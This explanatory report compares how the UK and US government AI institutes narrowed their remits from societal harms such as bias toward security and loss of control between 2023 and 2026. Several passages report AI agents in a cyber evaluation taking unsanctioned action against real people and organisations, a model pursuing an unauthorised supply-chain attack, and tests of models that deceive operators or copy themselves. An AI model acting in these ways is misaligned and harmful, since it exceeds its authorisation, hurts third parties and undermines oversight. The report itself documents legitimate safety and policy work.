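# How government AI institutes choose between societal harms and security risks

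## What are government AI institutes, and what were they set up to do?

A government AI institute is a technical body that a state funds to test or study the most capable AI systems. The first two date from November 2023, when the United Kingdom launched one and the United States announced another. A year later, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such a body: the UK, the US, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the European Union. The EU's AI Office regulates companies, but the British, American and Japanese institutes have no regulatory power and rely mostly on companies' consent.

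The founders of the British and American AI safety institutes spoke of risks ranging from biased chatbots to biological weapons. Later governments narrowed both institutes' remits and renamed them. The UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and, in autumn 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). How much either government gave up depends on what the founders had asked for, which differed more between the two countries than the institutes' matching names suggest.

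### What an institute does

The institutes' main work is evaluation, which means structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Developers agree to give government staff access to a model, often before its public release. The US center, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced deals with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently supply versions with weakened safeguards or none. Testers can then see what the model is able to do when it doesn't refuse requests.

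Staff then set the model to work. For weapons risks they may use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule. FedScoop, in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), reported on one called DualChem, which the company Scale AI published to help agencies judge the risk of models in chemistry. Another design measures "uplift", meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Methods for this are still unsettled: the agency opened a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for public comment only in late November 2026. ("SI" is for "super intelligence", the term US agencies now use.)

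*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for its institute, describes staff testing a system's safeguards by trying to break them with automated or hand-written attacks. To look for loss of control, staff check whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself without help or adapt when people try to intervene. Societal effects are harder to detect before release, so ministers expected part of that testing to happen afterwards, using usage data and incident reports.

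A bad evaluation result does not stop a release. British ministers said that evaluations were not pass/fail tests, and they did not let the institute certify any system as "safe" or take part in release decisions. They also admitted that evaluators can underestimate a system. A government gets early warning of problems, plus whatever influence comes from telling a company about a problem before its customers find it.

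Besides testing models, institutes research safer systems, write guidance for industry, advise ministers and exchange findings with partner governments. Nearly all of this still depends on voluntary agreements, even in the US, where the government's interest in testing has grown. A June 2026 executive order set up classified benchmarks for models' hacking abilities and gave the National Security Agency the leading role. The order only asks participating developers to share certain models for up to 30 days before their first release to trusted partners, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The White House finished a voluntary testing framework that August but did not publish the document or the metrics, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

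### Four kinds of risk, and where they run together

*Societal harms* are damage that the ordinary use of AI does to many people, such as discrimination, misinformation, emotional dependence and job loss. For example, software that landlords buy to screen tenants by old eviction records might turn away one racial group far more often than others, without anyone intending harm.

*Security risks* come from hostile or criminal use, as when a thief uses a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software.

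*Catastrophic risks* are events that could kill or harm very large numbers of people. The usual example, a model that guides a non-expert through making a biological weapon, is also a security risk.

*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop. A system that copied itself to outside computers and deceived the staff trying to shut it down would be an example. In extreme cases, loss of control is also a catastrophic risk, but it fits awkwardly under "security" because there is no attacker.

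AI-made images of child sexual abuse show how loose these boundaries are. The images harm real people now, and making them is also a crime that police can pursue. When Sunak announced the British institute in October 2023, in the *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he listed child sexual abuse among criminal uses of AI, alongside cyberattacks, disinformation and fraud. President Biden's order of the same month, *Executive Order 14110* (2023) in the Federal Register, treated the images as a matter of media authenticity, covering them in a passage on synthetic content alongside watermarks and labels.

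Mass persuasion is even harder to classify. British ministers listed it twice in the founding paper, once with large disinformation campaigns among the capabilities that malicious actors could exploit, and again with damage to democracy and trust among societal impacts. The same experiment, such as measuring how far conversation with a model shifts people's opinions, might be used in both cases. The category depends on who is assumed to be responsible, so persuasion is a security risk if a hostile state runs the campaign and a societal harm if a popular chatbot influences millions of its own users. Fraud is also classified inconsistently, since Biden's order opens by naming it as a societal harm and Sunak listed it among the crimes.

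A government can stop using a category's name but continue some of the work under another, or end the work without changing the name. Working out what an institute has dropped therefore requires checking which tests it still runs as well as which categories it lists.

### The British mandate: everything, tentatively

Sunak promised that the new institute would cover the full range of risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". Of the extreme risks, he said that losing control of AI was unlikely, that some experts thought it would never happen, and that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. He argued that a state body was needed because companies should not assess themselves and only governments can properly assess risks to national security. The UK government's launch release of November 2, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*,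 repeated the range almost word for word, and ministers gave Parliament the same account.

The founding paper turned the phrase into a program. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, through evaluations, research and the exchange of information. Early evaluations would "likely" cover four areas:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone commit cybercrime, acquire weapons or run disinformation campaigns;
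- societal impacts, including psychological effects, privacy, biased outputs, systemic discrimination and trust in institutions;
- the safety and security of the systems themselves, such as whether safeguards withstand attack;
- loss of control.

Bias and loss of control thus had equal prominence, and the research plans also included societal work, such as tools to find bias in training data and ways to reduce the "filter bubbles" of personalized assistants. The definition of AI safety covered all of this, since it meant preventing harms of any type, deliberate or accidental, including psychological, social and economic ones. In 2023, "AI security" meant only protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. The institute's later name uses "security" more broadly.

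Ministers made a stronger case for state involvement in some of the four areas than in others. On national security, they argued that only governments could run the tests, because the tests need very sensitive knowledge. On societal impacts, they planned to build on existing work by the Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and two research programs. The paper also committed the institute to research that others cannot or do not take forward. A later minister could use these statements to argue for leaving bias to others. Nobody drew that conclusion in 2023, and it does not strictly follow, since outside groups studying bias may lack the access to unreleased models that a government can negotiate. But the word "likely" also meant that the government could drop one of the four areas without breaking a promise.

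### The American mandate: a wide order, a narrower institute

Biden's order was at least as broad as anything in Britain. Its first paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, displaced workers, stifled competition and risks to national security. Its eight guiding principles include civil rights, consumer protection and privacy. But the order covered the whole federal government, and it assigned most of the work on rights to departments other than Commerce. The Attorney General was to coordinate enforcement of civil-rights law where AI was involved, the Labor Department was to write guidance on hiring by federal contractors, and the housing department was to write guidance on tenant screening.

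The order required NIST to create benchmarks for AI capabilities that could cause harm, and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as its two examples. NIST also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find a system's flaws. This work included discrimination, because the order's definition of red-teaming covers the search for "harmful or discriminatory outputs".

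The only compulsory element was a reporting requirement. Until the Commerce Department set other thresholds, companies training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations had to report to the department and include the results of any red-team tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication. The requirement gave the new institute no power of its own.

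| Subject | UK government paper, November 2023 | Order in the Federal Register, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | Institute, under societal impacts | Mostly the Attorney General and the labor, housing and health departments; part of NIST's red-teaming guidelines |
| Disinformation | Institute, under both dual-use capabilities and societal impacts | Named as a societal harm; Commerce to report on labeling and detecting AI-made content |
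| Child sexual abuse images | Absent from the four areas | Commerce, in the same report on AI-made content |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Institute, under dual-use capabilities | NIST for biosecurity benchmarks; Energy Department for tools to evaluate biological, chemical and nuclear threats |
| Cyberattacks | Institute, under dual-use capabilities | NIST benchmarks |
| Loss of control | Institute, as an area of its own | Part of the definition of a dangerous model; company reports on self-replication |

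The order assigned these tasks to Commerce and NIST. Two days after Biden signed it, the department announced an institute to carry them out. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, set standards for authenticating AI-made content, and give researchers places to examine emerging risks and "known impacts". A summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), also listed privacy-preserving AI and the mitigation of algorithmic discrimination. So the American institute's plans included societal harms, but gave them a smaller and less clearly defined role than the British institute did.

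The strategy that followed in May 2024 did little to settle the matter. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released it as an AI summit opened in Seoul. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* lists its three goals as advancing the science of AI safety, spreading good practice, and supporting institutions and coordination in the field. None of these goals names a particular harm, so a director could have cited the strategy to justify testing for either racial bias or help with anthrax.

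This difference matters when comparing the two countries. The British government dropped bias, a named area of work, from its institute's remit. In the US, much of what a new president could undo was outside the institute, in instructions to other departments.

### Mandate, name, budget and output

A body's *mandate* is the set of tasks it is given by law, orders or ministers. Its *capacity* is the staff, money, computing power and access to models it can use for those tasks. Its *output* is what it produces. A body's name is an unreliable guide to all three, though people often rely on it.

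The latest American renaming changed little of what the center does, as far as its published task list shows. The new vocabulary comes from an executive order of September 29, 2026, which also led NASA to edit its public pages, as Friesen's *What is Super Intelligence?* (2024) now records. SSTI, a US organization that follows science and technology policy, reproduced the task list that Commerce issued for CAISI in June 2025. The list on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* begins with nearly the same sentences, with "SI" in place of "AI". It still includes voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks" to national security.

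Institutes with similar-sounding missions can have very different budgets. Araujo and colleagues put the American institute's funding at $10 million for 2024–25, with around a dozen staff, against £100 million and dozens of researchers in Britain. Their table spreads the British sum over the period to 2030. The British institute's founding paper set out a larger commitment, in which the £100 million was an initial investment in the task force that became the institute, and the task force's 2024–25 budget would be repeated every year for the rest of the decade, provided the need continued. On either account, the British institute could attempt things that the American one could only write guidance about. The British institute was also promised priority access to the national AI supercomputers.

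Output is the hardest of these to observe. The US center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and its agreements allow for testing in classified settings. Outsiders cannot tell from that total how staff divided their time among risks. An institute may do much more work than it publishes, or it may do very little of what a broad mandate covers. Critics were already raising the second concern in 2024, when Araujo and colleagues recorded the charge that the first institutes had specialized too much and might be neglecting fairness and bias. Both bodies still had "safety" in their names and operated under their founding mandates at the time.

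## What did the UK institute drop when it was renamed in 2025?

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The institute had published almost nothing on bias before then, so it dropped a promise more than a program of research. Ministers had said in 2023 that government testers would examine advanced models for biased outputs and discrimination, and Kyle withdrew that task without clearly giving it to anyone else. The institute kept studying other societal harms, such as persuasion and emotional dependence on chatbots, and within months it had a new team for them.

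### One change in several wordings

Kyle spoke at the Munich Security Conference, a few days after an international AI summit in Paris. In his department's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, officials wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" but on the most serious risks, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In the same release, Kyle promised that the institute's work "won't change". Commentators have since contrasted the two statements. Ian Hogarth, who chaired the institute, supported Kyle's statement and said that its focus had been on security "from the start".

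In the speech itself, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle instead said that because the institute's scientists are not politicians, they "are not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination". That does not rule out testing for bias. A tester can measure how often a model recommends a lower salary for a woman than for an equally qualified man without ruling on what the law should forbid, although the tester does have to choose a definition to measure against. The reference to freedom of speech is odder, since the founding paper had given the institute no task concerning it. The closest topic in that paper was disinformation, and Kyle was presumably answering people who regard work against disinformation as policing opinion.

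Ten days later, Kyle gave Parliament two more versions. His written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), said that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on", and that its work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias. On the same day, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) returned to the press release's firmer wording, writing that the institute "will not focus on" such issues. Under the statement's wording, staff could still do some work on bias. The letter refers to future work, and a research director would probably read it as an instruction.

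Some reporters concluded that the institute had also dropped loss of control. In *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote in Fortune that the institute no longer appeared to be focusing on the potential for AI "running amok". He had some grounds for this, because officials had left the subject out of the press release. But Kyle told the Munich audience that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control, and that losing control of advanced systems would be catastrophic and "must be avoided at all costs". In his statement and his letter of February 24, he also repeated a warning from the 2025 International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Kyle therefore cut back only one of the four areas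 in the founding paper, societal impacts.

### Where the bias work was supposed to go

The omission drew immediate criticism. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies AI's effects on society, said he was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly cut bias from the renamed institute's scope. In The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and argued that inaction could turn the public against AI. He also said it was unclear whether ministers had any other plan for these harms. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organization Full Fact called the move a "disappointing downgrade" of ethical considerations. He argued that if the government avoided questions about the data used to train models, the largest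 internet platforms would settle them. Meyer asked the government who would now monitor bias but had received no answer when his article appeared.

Kyle answered in the letter to Onwurah that his own department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance. The challenge supports the development of "socio-technical solutions" to discrimination, and the assurance work is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

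This answers about half of the objection, because it shows that the government had not given up the subject. But as Kyle described them, one program helps people develop remedies and the other helps organizations adopt AI responsibly. Neither sends government staff to test an unreleased frontier model for discrimination, which outside groups can rarely do for themselves. If a model ranks job applicants with foreign names lower, employers who each audit their own hiring software may find the fault one at a time, after many products built on that model have gone on sale, whereas a single test before the model's release could find it for all of them.

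The reply became harder to rely on in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the department that Kyle had been describing. According to its fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the Cabinet Office took AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services and the AI Security Institute. The culture department took online safety, misinformation and disinformation. The Office for Equality and Opportunity moved from the Cabinet Office to the housing and local government ministry. Neither the Fairness Innovation Challenge nor AI assurance appears in the fact sheet. Assurance may have moved with AI strategy, but it is unclear who now runs the Challenge, or whether anyone does.

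### What the institute had done before February 2025

Before it was renamed, the institute had prepared to study societal harms. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, would join as a research director to lead "societal impacts work". The institute had 23 technical researchers at that point and aimed for 50 to 60 by the end of the year. The same month, it published a description of its approach to evaluations, which gave national security and societal impacts as examples of the domains in which companies had agreed to testing. The trade association techUK (2024) listed four areas for testing before release: societal impacts, misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards.

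The first results, which came out in May 2024, covered three of those four areas but not societal impacts. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards and autonomous systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. The institute had evidently built some evaluation of societal impacts by November, because its review of its first year listed "the impacts on society" among the subjects of its evaluation suites.

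The AI Security Institute's blog, *Updates on AISI's work*, lists 25 posts from February 2024 up to the renaming. By a rough count, two are mainly about effects on society. One reports a study of whether people want AI to be more human-like, and the other invites applications for grants of up to £200,000 in "systemic AI safety". No title mentions bias. The grants came closest to the subject. Meyer found that the institute had invited proposals on how AI might reinforce societal biases when transport or emergency services use it.

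Counting titles is a crude measure, because a post about a round of model testing could include a bias test, and unpublished work isn't counted. Still, the count supports Hogarth's account of what the institute produced, which was mostly work on security and loss of control. His account of the institute's purpose, like Kyle's "always", doesn't fit the record, since Sunak had explicitly asked it to work on bias and misinformation, and Hogarth himself had hired a research director for societal impacts.

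### What happened to societal research afterwards

Three months after the Munich speech, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* set out six areas of risk. Three were kinds of misuse: cyberattacks, dangerous science and crime. A fourth was autonomous systems. The other two, "human influence" and "societal resilience", are societal by any ordinary reading. The institute described its resilience work as "a new research activity for 2025", so it was adding societal work soon after its minister had said that its focus was security.

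#### Crime

The most visible addition was the criminal misuse team, which Kyle announced in Munich as a partnership with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its early tests measured whether models comply with criminal requests. Staff and government partners wrote questions asking for technical help with crimes, such as how to embezzle from an employer without alerting the auditors. They reworded and repeated the questions to produce a large set, then tested a range of models on them. A language model graded each answer as substantial help, insubstantial help or a refusal. If a model often gives substantial help, its developer has not trained it well enough to refuse.

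The institute acknowledged that these tests were text-only, used single questions instead of conversations, and measured a model's willingness to help but not the quality of its help. Staff therefore planned to compare the help that models give on longer tasks with what people can manage using an internet search. Later posts describe a way of measuring how models assist in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, and an approach to AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Sunak had already named both subjects in 2023.

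#### Persuasion and emotional dependence

The human influence team runs laboratory studies with volunteers on open persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with chatbots, and influence too subtle for people to notice. In one game, a "detective" chats with another player and tries to work out that player's gender. The other player is told either to be honest or to deceive. A person or a chatbot can take either role, and the researchers have made the chatbot as humanlike as they can. Over repeated rounds, they can see how well the chatbot reads people's intentions and manipulates them, what kinds of deception it uses, and whether some groups of people are easier to fool.

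The team published more after the renaming. In September 2025, "Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?" reported a large study of how people use AI to find political information. In December 2025, the journal *Science* published the team's large-scale experiments on what makes conversational AI persuasive. An April 2026 paper found that the way users phrase their input affects how sycophantic a model is, meaning how readily it flatters them or agrees with them. In June 2026, the team published a test, in five languages and in both text and speech, of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. The blog lists all four under human influence, a category with only one post from before February 2025. The voter study is the most telling because misinformation was one of Sunak's two examples of "social harms" and Kyle had just assured people that the institute was not looking into freedom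 of speech.

The justification for the persuasion experiments did change. In the research agenda, staff described the chatbot's deceptive skills in the detective game as "a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". They also offered the team's expertise to colleagues who study cyberattacks, because attackers often begin by tricking an employee. The agenda also gives social reasons, including the erosion of people's autonomy and large-scale social instability. But a researcher can now defend the experiments to a security-minded minister without changing them.

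#### Societal resilience

In July 2025 the institute introduced its Societal Resilience team, which studies how people and organizations actually use AI. The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted* gives the team's first four priorities:

- critical overreliance, for example when the operators of an energy grid depend on AI for important decisions;
- emotional dependence on companions and other humanlike systems, especially among young and vulnerable people;
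- fraud and other crime;
- instability in financial markets where many AI agents make connected decisions.

Staff also wanted to watch AI's effects on the labor market, the information people receive, education, healthcare and justice. They argued that government had "a unique role" in studying questions that others might leave alone. The methods are closer to social science than to model testing and include interviews, case studies, field observation and usage data. By early 2026 the institute had run a pilot study with the government's new Future of Work Unit on how much AI models raise productivity in common workplace tasks. It had also analyzed 177,000 tools that AI agents use, to see what work people give the agents.

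The boundary between the societal and security teams is loose. The resilience team's list includes fraud, and the AI Security Institute filed its post on the crimes of the future under "Societal Resilience". So relabeling went in both directions, with staff justifying some research on manipulation as security work and classifying some research on crime as societal.

The six areas and four priorities do not include bias, discrimination or privacy, though the founding paper had named the last two. The institute's wider interests still leave room for work on discrimination, because anyone studying AI in courts or hospitals would soon encounter it.

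#### Grants

In April 2025 the institute announced 20 winners of the systemic safety grants it had advertised before the renaming. The grants would have totalled £4 million if each winner had received the maximum. A separate Challenge Fund had opened in March. techUK (2025) described it as money for research into preventing misuse, and by July the resilience team was also using it to fund work on its four priorities. The largest sum in the institute's published list went to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. In February 2026 the institute announced 60 alignment projects and said that total funding had reached £27 million with partners' help.

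| Subject | Before the renaming | After the renaming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | In the mandate and part of a grant call; no blog post about it | Ruled out by Kyle; not among the six research areas | Stopped as a named task |
| Persuasion and misinformation | In the mandate; little published | Study of voters; experiments in *Science* | Expanded, with security reasons added |
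| Emotional dependence | One study of attitudes to humanlike AI | A priority of the resilience team; studies of bonds with chatbots | Expanded |
| Work and jobs | No dedicated post | Monitoring of the labor market; productivity pilot | Added |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Named by Sunak; not a team of their own | Criminal misuse team with the Home Office | Added |
| Loss of control | In the mandate; tests and safety arguments | Tests of self-replication; alignment grants | Expanded |

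Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" therefore understated how much the work on most subjects would change. On bias, the promise was roughly true of the published research, because there had been so little of it, but the institute's mandate did change.

### Why ministers did it

The most common explanation for the renaming is political change in Washington. About three weeks earlier, President Trump had returned to office and rescinded Biden's order on AI. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety, and the UK then joined the US in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. British officials said the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security. Kyle went to Munich the same week. Meyer saw both steps as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump, and noted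 that the declaration's language on inclusion had made the US unlikely to sign anyway.

There is better evidence that American influence delayed the UK's AI bill. Labour had promised binding requirements for the companies that build the most powerful models. The planned bill would have made them submit models to the institute for testing, according to Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months*, and ministers repeatedly put it off because they feared a backlash from the new administration. Queen Mary University of London's commentary *The UK in the AI regulation debate* links the refusal in Paris to a wider effort to stay on good terms with Washington and avoid tariffs. TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* traces the claim about the bill to anonymous Labour sources who spoke to The Guardian.

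None of those sources discussed the institute's name. The case that the renaming was meant to align with Washington rests on its timing and wording, and the wording is the stronger evidence. The phrase "bias or freedom of speech" wasn't needed to launch a team on fraud and child abuse, but it makes sense as a signal to an administration hostile to diversity programs. Alignment with Washington doesn't explain the research well, though. Vance had dismissed safety as a topic, and within days Kyle called loss of control a catastrophe to avoid at all costs. The institute then put more money into preventing it. Kyle also wasn't copying an American name, since the US center was still called a safety institute until June.

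Kyle emphasized growth. Businesses "will only use these technologies if they can trust them", he said in Munich, and he assured companies that the institute's testing was no barrier to market access. The press release also announced a partnership with Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, to find uses for AI in public services. But the growth motive explains the stress on trust better than the decision about bias, because a hiring tool that discriminates also damages trust, which was Birtwistle's point about public opinion. Advocates of faster adoption were dissatisfied too. In ITIF's *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation complained that ministers were "doubling down" on narrow risks. She would have preferred an "AI Solutions Institute" that spread good practice in using AI.

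Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American group critical of the industry, raised an objection unrelated to bias, and the Anthropic deal bears on it. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, Khlaaf (2025) worried about the institute's new links with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory at a time when AI companies were offering their models for military and intelligence work. She argued that such models have security flaws of their own and that an adversary might extract sensitive data from them. Superficial checks carried out "under the banner of security" could make those systems look ready when they are not, so she wanted evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". Kyle did not address this in his letter to Onwurah, which gives the government's reply only on bias. The institute still depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests,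 and Khlaaf's point applies to all of its work, whichever risks it chooses.

Kyle also said that the new name matched what "most people would expect" of such a body, though he cited no survey. Voters may well expect a government laboratory to prioritize weapons over hiring software, but that doesn't show they want it to ignore hiring software. When the institute surveyed more than a thousand people about humanlike chatbots, most British respondents wanted AI not to express emotions and to disclose that it isn't human, which suggests that the public also has views on AI's everyday behavior.

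The claim that security had always been the priority is inaccurate as a history of the mandate, but it probably explains why the decision was easy. Ministers could drop the phrase about bias as a concession to Washington, or to investors, with almost no effect on the research under way. No bias team had to close, and few people inside the institute defended the promise because few staff were working on it.

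### Money, a new home and a letter to the prime minister

After the July 2026 reorganization, the institute was close to the center of power. Burnham also created an AI Taskforce to drive the government's overall strategy. Jade Leung, who had been the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, left those full-time posts at the end of September for personal reasons. She became the institute's vice-chair and the new taskforce's security adviser, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

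In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. That is more than the £100 million the government gave its AI task force at the start in 2023, although the Treasury did not say how many years the new sum covers. The same package gave £165 million to a biosecurity initiative, including a new AI Biosecurity Lab, and £130 million to two cyber-defense projects. The only societal item listed beside them was £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs and industry. The Treasury announced it separately from the institute's money, so Britain is again funding some societal research outside the body that tests models.

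Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* connected the funding package to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during testing. The institute had an incident of its own when AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Staff later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorized attack on a software supply chain. The institute's blog reflects these concerns. Of the 18 posts it lists between the identity test of early June and the end of October 2026, none is about effects on society, and many concern cyberattacks, biology or agents that exceed their instructions. Five months is a short period, and research on people takes longer to publish than a test of a new model, so the absence may be temporary, or it may be the start of the narrowing that critics had expected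 in 2025.

On November 29, 2026, the institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister about loss of control in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read two passages from the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, and Liam Byrne, a committee member, published the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence of faster development as a result. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could come to build more capable AI with no human involvement. They believed, while remaining "highly uncertain", that capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control,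 calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also told him current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

Burnham had asked the institute to publish the letter, and he used it to call for an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He proposed four principles: people should be able to control AI systems and step in when they go wrong, developers should report risks and incidents openly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public good and be kept from bad actors. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI and that the institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20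 meets in Miami. He offered companies the institute's help with independent evaluation and asked them to be transparent and responsible.

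## How did the US AI Safety Institute's mission change?

The US institute lost its societal topics in 2025 and much of its standing in 2026. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it and gave it a task list that omitted discrimination, privacy and the labeling of AI-made content. A year later President Trump assigned the government's new classified tests of AI hacking ability to other agencies, while the renamed institute went through two directors in about three months.

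These changes were three separate developments rather than a single retreat from AI safety. The Commerce Department narrowed the mandate by removing societal topics. The center then weakened as it lost leaders and some freedom to publish, while its budget stayed flat. Some security testing also moved to the National Security Agency (NSA) and other departments, so the government may now be doing more of it than before, out of public view. Restoring bias testing would therefore mean reversing different decisions than improving bioweapons tests would.

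### From the revoked order to the new name

Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This ended the requirement that companies report their largest training runs and red-team results to the Commerce Department, and removed the basis for the civil-rights tasks the order had assigned to other departments. The institute survived because Commerce had set it up by its own announcement and the institute's agreements with developers were voluntary.

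Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. That month the institute also announced the partnership with Scale AI that later produced the DualChem benchmark. A Scale executive told FedScoop that the company had asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. The institute was still taking on weapons work under its old name and without a director. In March NIST told its outside research partners to work on reducing "ideological bias" and stopped mentioning fairness, an early sign of what the institute would drop. NIST's list of the center's work suggests little activity for the next half-year, since it seems to jump from studies from the old institute's last months to an item about the AI Action Plan, which Trump launched in July.

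On June 3 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would be renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The complaint fits the institute poorly, since it had no power to regulate anyone. National security also remained a priority for Lutnick, and almost all the tasks he listed that day involve it.

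#### What Lutnick kept

The center would still make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. Lutnick's examples were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Staff would also keep writing guidelines with the rest of NIST and developing tests with the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

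He did tell the center to focus on "demonstrable" risks. Read strictly, that word excludes dangers nobody has yet shown in a test, though much of an evaluator's job is to find out whether a danger can be shown.

#### What he added

Most of the new tasks concerned other countries. The center would compare American and "adversary" AI systems, track the adoption of foreign ones and assess the state of international competition. It would look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems and for security flaws, including backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make software misbehave on command. It would also represent the US abroad in opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and help secure American "dominance" of international standards.

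Lobbying against foreign rules is an unusual task for a testing laboratory, because a body that argues American companies' case to foreign governments has a reason to want their models to do well in its own tests. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* singled out this lobbying as new, but also noted that the old institute had talked with allied governments about a level playing field for business, so there was a commercial interest under Biden too, though a milder one.

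#### What he left out

Discrimination and privacy, which were part of the 2023 plans, are missing from the list. So is the authentication of AI-made content, which had been more central to the institute's work. According to Nextgov, Kelly said in March 2024 that the institute was focusing on watermarking, which marks AI-made content so that people can tell it from real material. However, Lutnick's statement covers only the center, and other parts of NIST kept some broader work. NIST still offers its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI.

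Lutnick's list also omits loss of control. This is the clearest difference from Britain, where Peter Kyle kept the subject when he dropped bias in February 2025. The nearest item on Lutnick's list is "covert, malicious behavior", which he mentioned only in connection with adversaries' systems, although American models could also deceive their operators. His three named risks were examples, not a complete list, so staff could still have studied loss of control, but the mandate did not explicitly mention it.

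### Tests of Chinese models

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the center to study frontier models from China and publish the results. According to the news site CryptoRank, the tests were to cover both the models' capabilities and how closely they follow state narratives.

The center published its first result on September 30, 2025. Staff compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by the center with universities and other agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model won on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking tasks. One American model did about as well as DeepSeek's best across 13 performance benchmarks and cost 35% less on average.

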